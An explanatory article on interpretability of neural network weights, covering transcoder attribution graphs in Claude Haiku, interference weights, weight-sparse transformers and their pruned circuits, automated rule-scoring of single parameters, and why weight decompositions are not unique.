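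For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main paths to the answer "basketball". One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, and the other starts at Jordan's name and promotes basketball over football. When the researchers suppressed one path's features in the model itself, the answer's score changed greatly but the other path changed less, as expected from the graph. The researchers grouped similar features by hand, and the group names are loose. The Jordan group, for example, includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

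Addition gives the clearest example of weights that hold across prompts. When Haiku computes 36 + 59, some features track the rough size of the sum and others track its last digit. Most of the weights between features active on two-digit additions make sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features.

The intermediate features are necessary because no feature can compute "the sum is 5" in one step. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's input is a sum of one term for each number, so a feature that is on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No additive model can compute XOR for the same reason.

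When Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for the 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9 in the ones place. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 and 6 would give. Here we can use the weights to explain which features matter better than we can use them to predict the exact result of an edit.

### Weights that serve no purpose

Ameisen and colleagues found the weights between features hard to understand outside narrow tasks such as addition. For example, many of the largest weights of a feature that promotes names of games connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

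*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) attributes this to superposition. In the pentagon, the model's task is to copy each feature to itself, so only five of the 25 weights between features are useful. The other 20, such as the 0.309 from French to dogs, only produce interference, and the paper calls them interference weights. They really exist in the model, but training would remove them if the model had room for every feature.

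The note gives two ways to define which weights are real and which are artifacts of compression. One compares each weight with the weight the model would have without compression. The other removes a weight and counts it as real only if the loss rises. Both take too much computation for large models, since 10 million features form about 100 trillion pairs.

Useful and useless weights overlap in size in real models, so ignoring small weights would take less work but wouldn't reliably separate the two. Olah and colleagues therefore tested rougher signs that a weight is real, such as how often it has an effect and how large that effect is on average. In the toy models, they could find most of the weights that matter for the loss by using some of these signs. They describe the note as very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in all of it.

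Ameisen and colleagues had already tried one such filter, which multiplies each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly its two features are active together. This made the list for the game feature much easier to interpret, but the filter can miss inhibition. If the Texas feature always switches the France feature off, the two are never active together, so the filter scores the −2 weight between them as zero, even though that weight keeps "Paris, Texas" from counting as a mention of France.

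### A meaningless weight between two words

Confusing links between features could come from a poorly chosen dictionary rather than from superposition. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) address this possibility in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* by studying weights that need no dictionary. In their one-layer transformer, a direct path links each input token to each possible next token. The weights on this path are products of the model's own matrices, and they connect pieces of text, so there is no doubt about how to name what they connect.

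To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. So a weight can have a clear name at each end without describing anything useful the model does.

Turner and colleagues score every weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average rise in cross-entropy when they remove it. Its effectiveness estimates how far removing it shifts the output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a direct weight w to a token with probability p, the effectiveness on a text where the weight is in use is

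½ × w² × p × (1 − p)

A weight of 0.5 has an effectiveness score of 0.026 if the token has a probability of 0.3, but only 0.0001 if the probability is 0.001. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is large but scores very low, because other paths make "utions" implausible after "IN". Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and raised "E" to second place, behind "T".

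Large weights are sometimes helpful. For example, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text lead to Chinese punctuation and the building blocks of Chinese characters. Another feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its weight from the line-break token is small. It receives its signal through attention, and strong negative weights from other kinds of blank space keep it from responding to those. Someone who looked only at its largest positive weights would misunderstand how it works.

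To measure how much of the model is interference, Turner and colleagues wrote the whole model as links between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. This turned 2.9 million parameters into 331 million virtual weights. They then removed the least effective ones and measured the loss on new text. Before any were removed, the loss was about 3.38.

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss |
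|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Most of the weights are therefore nearly useless, but the rest are too many to read. In a random sample, about half improved the predictions on average, although some of those effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Keeping 90 per cent of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4 per cent of the weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

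Turner and colleagues doubt that a better filter would make much difference. They suspect the problem comes from using tokens and features as the units, and that the same model might need far fewer links between better-chosen units. They also expect similar interference in parameter decomposition, a method that writes a network's weights as a sum of simpler pieces.

*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* instead proposes removing most of the links during training, using a learned mask that sets most of the virtual weights to exactly zero. Two features are then either connected or not. This leaves far fewer links, but Turner and colleagues caution that such methods can make weights sparse without preserving what the model does.

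It is also unclear whether interference can safely be ignored. Olah and colleagues think it is quite likely to matter less than real weights for judging a model's aims, but they say this needs serious scrutiny. Interference may be one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that two small models shared counterintuitive patterns of interference between features. Interventions based on those patterns also predictably changed the behaviour of much larger models, including one with 70 billion parameters. This suggests that at least some interference is more than random noise.

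### How much of a model the replacement recovers

Links between transcoder features describe the original model only as well as the transcoder imitates it. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes two ways to use a transcoder. A full replacement model replaces every MLP's output with the transcoder's. A local replacement model also adds back the transcoder's errors on the given prompt.

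With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the full replacement matched the original model's top prediction on 50 per cent of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Transcoder reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for this model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku.

The local replacement always gives the same output as the original only because the researchers add its errors back. These errors appear in the graph as nodes that affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, which it refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors. The graph therefore could not show how the model had recognised the request, although explanations are most useful in unusual cases like this one.

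Freezing attention leaves another gap in the graph. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified that option, because that step happens in the attention pattern.

A stricter test is whether changes to the replacement model have the same effects as changes to the original model. Ameisen and colleagues ranked pairs of features by how strongly the first influences the second in the graph, then by how much suppressing the first changed the second in the original model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the researchers directly compared the effects of a change in the two models, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but differed more with every further layer.

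The researchers reply that they use the graphs to generate hypotheses, which they then test on the original model. In their case studies, the tests mostly confirmed the expected effects. They acknowledge that the tests were coarse, because they usually changed several features at once and chose the layers with the largest effect. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have jointly replicated and extended the approach.

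### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary reduces the reconstruction error but tends to break one feature into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became narrower as the transcoder grew.

The sparsity penalty encourages a dictionary to learn single features for combinations of concepts. Suppose "French" and "cooking" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and both have an activation of 1. Using two separate features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Using a single "French cooking" feature, also of length 1 and pointing halfway between them, gives a penalty of only 1.41. If the combination is common enough, a dictionary with spare capacity will learn a feature for it. The general "cooking" feature may then stay off for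 French recipes, a related problem called feature absorption.

Splitting also makes the links harder to read. It is as if a regression replaced area with "area of flats in old buildings", "area of flats in new buildings" and a hundred other inputs. Each coefficient would be correct, but none would give the value of a square metre in general.

Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by grouping related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information. They think concepts exist at several levels of generality that a flat list cannot fully represent, so they expect the solution to be a hierarchical dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting when they decompose the weights directly.

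### Objections to the form of the replacement

Bushnaq and colleagues also object that transcoders use functions of a different form from the network's own, which makes it hard to relate their explanations to the network's parameters. The 2.5 in the France example comes from the output direction of one transcoder feature and the input direction of another, and neither direction is part of the original model. A reader therefore can't tell from the 2.5 which of the MLP's weights to change to stop the model linking Paris to France. The objection applies less to links through attention, which include the model's own matrices, and not at all to the direct weight from "IN" to "utions".

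The replacement may also reach the right output by different steps from the model's. Suppose one layer of a model detects "Copenhagen", the next turns this into "Denmark", and a third turns that into "Danish". A cross-layer transcoder can use a single Copenhagen feature that writes the outputs of all three layers. The outputs still match, and the penalty is lower because one feature is active instead of three. But the graph shows Copenhagen leading straight to Danish, so readers can't tell from it that suppressing Denmark in the real model would change the answer.

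*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true steps are known. The transcoder rewrote multi-step circuits as sums of single steps, and common sparsity penalties favoured this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes led to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

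Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the same risk. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, their cross-layer transcoder did not show a chain in which features for the city and the country reinforced each other. They accept some of this in exchange for simpler graphs. On one example prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders. They hope that matching the original model's activations at every layer, not just its final output, limits how far the steps can differ. They say this does not guarantee the same steps, and suggest training future replacements to respond to changes as the original does.

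## The case that single weights can be made readable by training

Ordinary training adjusts all of a network's weights together to lower the loss, letting each take any value and doing nothing to keep them simple. If weights are unreadable because superposition packs several features into the same neurons, a different kind of training might avoid the problem. A group at OpenAI tested this idea by training language models in which nearly every weight is exactly zero. A neuron with few connections has fewer ways to mix unrelated concepts, so each nonzero weight is more likely to serve a single purpose.

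### Training with nearly all weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, keeping half the weights in a matrix containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2 would leave 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.2. A weight set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough to keep. All the weights could be nonzero at the start, and the share allowed to be nonzero fell gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero by the end.

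The researchers could make these models wide without adding nonzero weights. Most represent each token as a list of 2,048 numbers, called channels, which leaves more room for a concept to have its own channel. If ordinary networks are noisy versions of larger ones, as Elhage and colleagues suggested, weight-sparse training is an attempt to produce something like the larger network directly.

Gao and colleagues made one exception to sparsity. They added a full table with a number for every pair of tokens. Given the latest token, these numbers raise or lower the score of each possible next token. Without the table, the model would have to use its few weights to memorise which tokens often follow each other. They accepted these extra parameters because each has a simple meaning.

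### Pruning a model to one task

Even a sparse model has too many weights to read at once, so Gao and colleagues looked for the part that performs one task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one task, the model must close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they attached an on-off switch to every node. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one of the token's channels. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training text. They then searched for the smallest set of nodes that keeps the task's cross-entropy at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the correct token. The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them form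 the circuit.

On average across the tasks, these circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than equally accurate circuits from a dense model, which is an ordinary model with few or no zero weights. The two models, one sparse and one dense, predicted Python code about equally well. When Gao and colleagues instead removed the circuit and kept everything else, the model performed the task badly.

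### Nine weights that close a string

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. When a line of code begins with print(", the model should later predict a closing double quote, and when it begins with print(', a closing single quote. The diagram published by Gao and colleagues has 12 nodes and nine weights, which connect as follows:

| Number of weights | From | To |
|---|---|---|
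| 1 | Channel 207, for an opening double quote | Neuron 863, which detects double quotes |
| 1 | Channel 205, for an opening single quote | Neuron 2790, which detects single quotes |
| 2 | Each of the two neurons | Channel 985, which is positive for either quote |
| 2 | Each of the two neurons | Channel 460, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one |
| 1 | Channel 985 | The key of an attention head |
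| 1 | Channel 460 | The value of the same head |
| 1 | The head's value | Channel 83, which affects the prediction |

The first six weights are in the first MLP and turn the two kinds of quotation mark into a record of where the string began and which mark began it. The last three are in an attention head ten layers later. The head multiplies a query from the current token by a key from each earlier token, and the softmax turns these products into shares of attention. The head then adds up the earlier tokens' values in proportion to their shares.

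In this circuit, the query is practically constant, so the key alone determines where the head attends. As an invented example, suppose the query-key product is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The opening quote then gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20), or about 95 per cent, of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens' values are zero, the head outputs about 0.95 or −0.95. The sign determines which mark the model predicts.

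The description also explains what each weight contributes. Without the weight from channel 985 to the key, the head would spread its attention evenly over the 21 tokens, and its output would fall to about 0.05. Without the weight from channel 460 to the value, the head would still attend to the opening quote but would copy no information about its type.

The numerical values of the weights, such as 0.18 and −2.5 in the diagram, are less informative. Reversing the signs of the weights both into and out of the head's value would leave the model's output unchanged. A minus sign on one of these weights therefore has no meaning on its own, unlike the minus sign on a regression coefficient for a building's age. A reader has to follow the whole path to know which way the weight pushes the prediction.

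The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine in the table. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that someone could find such a circuit without choosing a task first. But when they examined the circuit's nodes on the full range of training text, only some kept exactly the same meaning.

Other circuits are more complicated. A model predicts whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and comparing the average with a threshold. This description covers six channels with 283 connections and leaves out parts with another 1,217. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

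### Drori's objection that the circuits may be unfaithful

A circuit can be easy to read and still misdescribe the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple English stories and pruned them in nearly the same way. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, though the result was weaker on a third, and the circuits looked interpretable. But Drori found four reasons to doubt that they show what the original models do.

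The first is that pruning can find a circuit for a nonsensical task. Drori looked for circuits that complete "when leo went to the woods," with "is", and the same sentence about Rita with "when". No sensible model does this, but about 30 nodes were enough to do it with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. So pruning can assemble a new behaviour from a model's parts as well as uncover an existing one.

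Pruned circuits can also skip a step that the original model performs. In one model, an attention head attended from the last token to the name. After pruning, the head attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining value channels were close to zero for everything except names.

Pruning can also change what a node means. One node was positive on male names in the original model and negative on female names after pruning. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model. The weights on either side of a node keep their values during pruning even when the node's concept changes, so the same weight may need a different interpretation afterwards.

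The fourth problem appears when the circuit meets new sentences. Drori pruned a model on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two names always had opposite genders. Two rules fit these sentences equally well:

| Sentence | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged … | him | him |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged … | him | her |

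The original model must have used something like the first rule, since it gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 even when both names had the same gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, so someone who read one of them would have predicted the opposite of what the model does.

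The normalisation step may be part of the explanation. Pruning removes many small contributions to the right answer, and normalisation then magnifies the few that are left. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the original model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so normalisation can't be the only cause.

The OpenAI circuits may be more faithful than Drori's. Drori set pruned nodes to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, but later wondered whether averages would have been more faithful, even though the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues also tested their descriptions of individual nodes by manually changing activations. However, their check that removing a circuit ruins the task doesn't resolve Drori's concern about faithfulness, since a node can be necessary in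 the original model but do a different job there than in the circuit.

Gao and colleagues had warned that their circuits are not fully faithful. They describe a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which replaces the activation of a supposedly irrelevant node with its activation on any other text. If the node is irrelevant, the behaviour should persist. Early on, they found this test much harder to pass than one that replaces the activation with an average.

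In the comments on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition reported similar failures. Removing many nodes at once lets a search find removals that cancel each other out, as h1 and h2 did in the XOR network. The researcher suggested letting an adversary choose which of the unselected nodes to remove, picking the combination that harms the prediction most. A circuit that still predicts well under this test cannot depend on a lucky cancellation. Drori had also cited earlier work in which similar pruning performed well on vision tasks even in models with random weights. Another commenter asked whether this was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that an untrained network contains small subnetworks that would perform about as well as the full network if trained on their own. Drori replied that nobody had trained the subnetworks in the cited work.

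Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. A test of the weights themselves must therefore avoid pruning.

### Writing and scoring a rule for each weight

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and left the rest of the model intact. They asked whether a short rule can identify the tokens where a weight matters, across all kinds of training text and without choosing a task.

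The researchers set one weight at a time to zero, ran the model on a body of text, and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's prediction at every token. For each weight, they gave a language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, the passages that accounted for 90 per cent of the total divergence, with eight tokens of context on each side. The language model wrote up to 100 candidate rules, each a short Python function that returns true or false for a given token. One rule returns true when the token is "import" or "from".

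To score a rule, they ran the model with the weight switched on only where the rule is true, and again with the weight on only where the rule is false. In the formulas below, L is the intact model's cross-entropy, L(off) is the cross-entropy with the weight removed everywhere, and L(true) and L(false) belong to the two partial versions:

recovery = 1 − (L(true) − L) / (L(off) − L)

inverse = 1 − (L(false) − L) / (L(off) − L)

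score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss L is 2.34000 and that removing the weight raises it to 2.34040. Restoring the weight only where the rule is true lowers the loss to 2.34004, so recovery is 1 − 0.00004/0.00040 = 0.90. Restoring it only where the rule is false lowers the loss to 2.34034, so inverse is 1 − 0.00034/0.00040 = 0.15. The score is the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.15, so it is 0.85.

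A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens. Without the second condition, a rule that is true for every token would get a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, even though it explains nothing about the weight. A rule that is true for a random set of tokens would score about the fraction of tokens in that set, so under this limit it would typically score at most 0.5.

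The rule for "import" and "from" had a recovery of 100 per cent and an inverse of 0 per cent. Removing its weight changed the average cross-entropy by only 0.00042, because the weight matters for just two of the many words in Python code.

### How many weights pass

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested samples of nonzero MLP weights from two sparse models and two dense ones. The sparse models were a code model from Gao and colleagues, in which about 99 per cent of the weights are zero, and a model Drori had trained on stories, in which about 98 per cent are zero. The dense models were another that Drori had trained on stories and Pythia-70m, a small model trained on general text.

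They divided the text into 12 parts and used one to write and choose the rules. With 100 attempts, the best rule may score well on that part by chance, so they scored it again on one new part. For the strictest test, which they call robust, they scored it on ten new parts and required an average of at least 0.75 that was also clearly above what noise could produce.

| Model | Same text | One new text | Robust, ten new texts |
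|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On the original text, the sparse story model's rate of apparently readable weights is only 1.6 times that of the dense story model, but its robust rate is 6.4 times as high. Under the strictest test, both sparse models keep at least 40 per cent of their initial rate, while the dense story model keeps about 11 per cent and Pythia about 3 per cent. Most of the weights that seemed readable in the dense models therefore seemed so only because of the particular text used.

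The researchers repeated the scoring on different texts. In the sparse models, about 85 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores came from differences between weights that persisted across texts. In Pythia the figure was 47 per cent, so more than half of the variation depended on which text the researchers used.

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which matches none of the columns in the table. It is closer to the 20 to 30 per cent that the introduction gives for weights whose removal has a large effect. The abstract of the version at the machine learning conference ICML, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones. Those figures correspond to the test on one new text. The robust rates of 15.0 and 9.6 per cent are better estimates because they depend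 least on luck.

Weights in dense models may also fail because each has too small an effect to measure. When removing a weight changes the cross-entropy by less than a millionth, numerical noise hides any rule. Dense models have very few weights with a large effect. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of such weights are robustly interpretable. But the sparse models still do better when compared only on weights with effects of similar size. And if most weights in a dense model have almost no effect on their own, that is what the distributed view predicts.

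Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that a weight of exactly zero needs no explanation, so the great majority of parameters in a sparse model can be counted as explained. This is true, but that share is a poor measure of how readable the nonzero weights are, since adding unused zeros to a model would raise it. The zeros are still useful because they reduce what a reader has to examine. If a neuron takes input from only nine of 2,048 channels, for example, the reader can ignore the other 2,039.

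### A digit neuron with nine input weights

One neuron in the sparse code model is active mostly on numbers, and someone who looked only at its activations would call it a digit detector. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the automated method gave each its own rule. The rules fall into several groups, including rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers and for numbers in general.

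A simplified version with three inputs and invented weights shows how this works:

neuron = ReLU(2 × one-digit + 2 × two-digit + 2 × three-digit − 1)

Each input is 1 if the token is a number of that length and 0 otherwise. The neuron's activation is 1 for "7", "42" and "200", and 0 for "print". Setting the weight on the two-digit input to zero reduces the activation for "42" to 0 and leaves the other three unchanged. The rule for that weight is therefore "the token is a two-digit number", although the neuron responds to all numbers.

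These weights resemble regression coefficients on yes-or-no inputs. Each has a name at one end and matters in a group of cases that a person can recognise. The resemblance is weaker in the real neuron, since a rule for when a weight matters does not prove that the channel behind it represents exactly that property. Some rules may also be unreliable, because noise can produce a high score for a weight that has almost no effect. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim flag the score of any weight whose removal changes the cross-entropy by less than 0.00001.

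A neuron in Drori's sparse story model has 86 nonzero input weights, and its activations suggest that it detects verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". The researchers examined the 20 weights with the largest effects, since the other 66 had effects too small to measure:

| Group | Weights | Where the weights matter |
|---|---|---|
| Speech verbs | 6 | "said", "shouted", "called" |
| Verbs of thought | 3 | "thought", "believed" |
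| Modal verbs | 1 | "would", "could" |
| Punctuation | 7 | Commas and full stops between clauses |
| Narrower rules | 3 | "as", "called out", verbs of physical action |

The weights for speech verbs raise the neuron's activation, while those for verbs of thought and modal verbs lower it. Activations alone would not show this, because each one combines the opposing contributions into a single value. But the grouping is partly a matter of judgement. The weight for modal verbs recovered only 27 per cent of its effect, well below the threshold, and the researchers kept its label because it fitted the others. They also list the weight for "as", with a recovery of 1.22, among their strongest examples, although elsewhere they treat values above 1 as numerically unreliable.

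### What the rules leave out

A rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. A reader who knows that a weight matters at "import" and "from" still does not know which next tokens it makes more likely, or by how much. The test therefore answers only one of the four questions about a parameter.

The test may also miss readable weights because its rules depend on nearby tokens. Most rules test a single token, and few look further than two or three. A weight that matters whenever a passage is about a person would fail, because a short Python function cannot recognise that. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. Its best score was −0.98 when the rules could use only the current token, which does not show whether a string is open, and 0.83 when they could also use the eight tokens before it. The researchers regard their rates as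 a lower limit on what the test could find.

The share of weights that passed also depended on the language model used. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the procedure with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, the share differed by up to about 30 percentage points and was higher with stronger language models. The four tested models stayed in the same order with each language model. The comparison between sparse and dense models is therefore much more reliable than any single percentage, and a better language model might raise the rates.

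Removing one weight at a time can also make important weights look unimportant, because when two weights do the same job, removing either may change little. The test texts resembled the training data, so nobody yet knows whether the rules hold on unusual inputs.

### The cost of sparse training

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips multiply solid blocks of numbers very quickly, but scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. The researchers expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, even on specially designed chips.

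If the total number of parameters is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better, because the nonzero weights can go in more places and each neuron has fewer of them. Training for longer generally improves predictions but makes circuits larger.

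This trend is encouraging, but the comparison covered only models with between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues say that going beyond tens of millions while keeping the circuits readable remains a challenge. Their more complex circuits still contain nodes that serve several purposes. They acknowledge that more capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

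A forum post by a member of the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the expense a "terrible cost" of being certain that no interference weights remain. The post treats the need to train a new model as a drawback of the method, not its purpose. Gao and colleagues want to build a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for mechanisms that larger dense models share.

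They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. In one experiment, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to predict a single quote. A similar experiment on the punctuation at the end of a line had a weaker effect. Even when the translation works, the readable weights are the sparse model's, and the dense model's own weights are no easier to read than before.

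## Whether there is one correct way to divide the weights

Anyone who claims that a group of weights stands for a concept assumes that the group is a real part of the network. If two researchers can divide the same network differently and both divisions pass every test, it is unclear whether either division describes the network or is only a product of the method used.

Regression has a milder version of this problem when one input is an exact combination of the others. Suppose every flat had exactly one room per 25 square metres. The terms 3,000 × area, 2,000 × area + 25,000 × rooms, and 4,000 × area − 25,000 × rooms would give the same price for every flat, so we could not choose between them from the data. Adding one flat with a different ratio of rooms to area would make the fit unique. More data cannot do this for a neural network, because many settings of its weights give the same output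 for every possible input.

### Changing every weight but not the function

Swapping the neurons of the XOR network and rescaling one of them by 10 gives a network with different weights:

k1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

k2 = ReLU(10·x1 + 10·x2 − 10)

output = k1 − 0.2·k2

With both inputs on, k1 is 2 and k2 is 10, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0, as before. The other three outputs are also unchanged. The number of ways to order a layer of 3,072 neurons, the size Bushnaq and colleagues used, has more than 9,000 digits.

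Rescaling works with ReLU because multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. This isn't true of GELU, the smooth curve used in Bushnaq and colleagues' model. GELU turns 1 into 0.84 and 10 into almost 10, so the output grows about 12 times, and rescaling changes what the network computes. Swapping neurons works with any curve.

Rotation is more disruptive for a reader of weights. In the toy model that stores five features in two numbers, p and q, nothing depends on where the pentagon starts. Turning it by 30 degrees, so that French lies exactly along p, changes all ten weights:

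| | French | Dogs | Football | Cooking | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, before | 0.866 | −0.208 | −0.995 | −0.407 | 0.743 |
| p, after | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| q, before | 0.500 | 0.978 | 0.105 | −0.914 | −0.669 |
| q, after | 0 | 0.951 | 0.588 | −0.588 | −0.951 |

The weight from French to q was 0.500 and is now zero, but the model's outputs are the same. A French text still gives dogs a recovered value of 1 × 0.309 + 0 × 0.951 = 0.309. In general, when a rotation R is applied to the weights W, the model multiplies the features by (RW)ᵀ(RW), which equals WᵀW because RᵀR is the identity. The angles between features therefore have a meaning that the ten weights lack, as do the virtual weights between features, which depend only on those angles and the lengths of the directions.

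Rotation is possible here because no nonlinear function acts on p or q separately. In a layer of neurons, a nonlinear function such as ReLU acts on each value separately, so rotation can change the result. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU does not change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The neurons therefore fix a set of axes, although features need not lie along them.

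Some parts of a transformer allow many changes to the weights that leave the output the same, and other parts allow few. The list of numbers for each token passes between layers through matrices that only multiply and add, so one can rotate the list and adjust every matrix that reads or writes it. RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, divides the list by a measure of its length, which rotation preserves. It also multiplies each number by a learned scale, but one can move those scales into the next matrices beforehand. Older normalisation steps that subtract the average allow fewer rotations, because the subtraction treats one direction differently from the others. Within an attention head, the queries and keys can change together as long as their products stay the same, but encoding word order by rotating pairs of numbers allows far fewer such changes. Weight-sparse training also restricts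 rotation, since rotating a matrix that is mostly zeros usually makes many of the zeros nonzero.

### Splitting one matrix into pieces

Even if the weights themselves are fixed, there remains the question of how to group them. Parameter decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Take the simplest possible matrix, which receives two numbers, u and v, and passes them on unchanged. Here are two ways to split it:

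| | Reads | Adds to first output | Adds to second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split A, piece 1 | u | u | 0 |
| Split A, piece 2 | v | 0 | v |
| Split B, piece 1 | u + v | (u + v)/2 | (u + v)/2 |
| Split B, piece 2 | u − v | (u − v)/2 | −(u − v)/2 |

Both splits add up to u and v. Turning the two directions by any other angle gives another split, so there are infinitely many. Allowing more pieces than the rank of the matrix adds further possibilities. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) allows this so that its method can find features in superposition.

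Different splits can add up to the same matrix, so the method also looks for the one that needs the fewest pieces on each input. Suppose u is on for French texts, v is on for texts about dogs, and few texts are both. For a French text with u = 1 and v = 0, split A needs one piece. Split B needs two, because its pieces contribute (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and leaving out either gives the wrong output, so A is the better split here. But if u and v were always either equal or opposite, B would need one piece and A would need two, so the best split depends on the data as well as the matrix. If every mixture of u and v were equally common, almost every input would need both pieces of any such split, and counting pieces would give no reason to prefer one split.

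Preferring decompositions that use few pieces at a time can also favour a worthless one. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a separate piece for each training text, chosen so that this piece alone reproduces the model's output on that text. One more piece makes the total equal the original weights. Only one piece is active at a time, but this is a lookup table that someone could build without looking inside the network. Bushnaq and colleagues exclude it by requiring that unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination, since leaving in some of the pieces made for other texts would spoil the output. They have not settled how strict this test should be, because a determined search for combinations that spoil the output can exploit interference that hardly ever matters in practice.

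### Different models that fit the same data

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that regressions have a similar problem even when each fit is unique. A researcher looking for the best regression with five inputs out of 30 candidates has 142,506 sets of inputs to compare. Breiman observed that many of the resulting regressions usually have an error within 1 per cent of the lowest, and that they can lead to quite different conclusions about which inputs matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses describe the same event differently.

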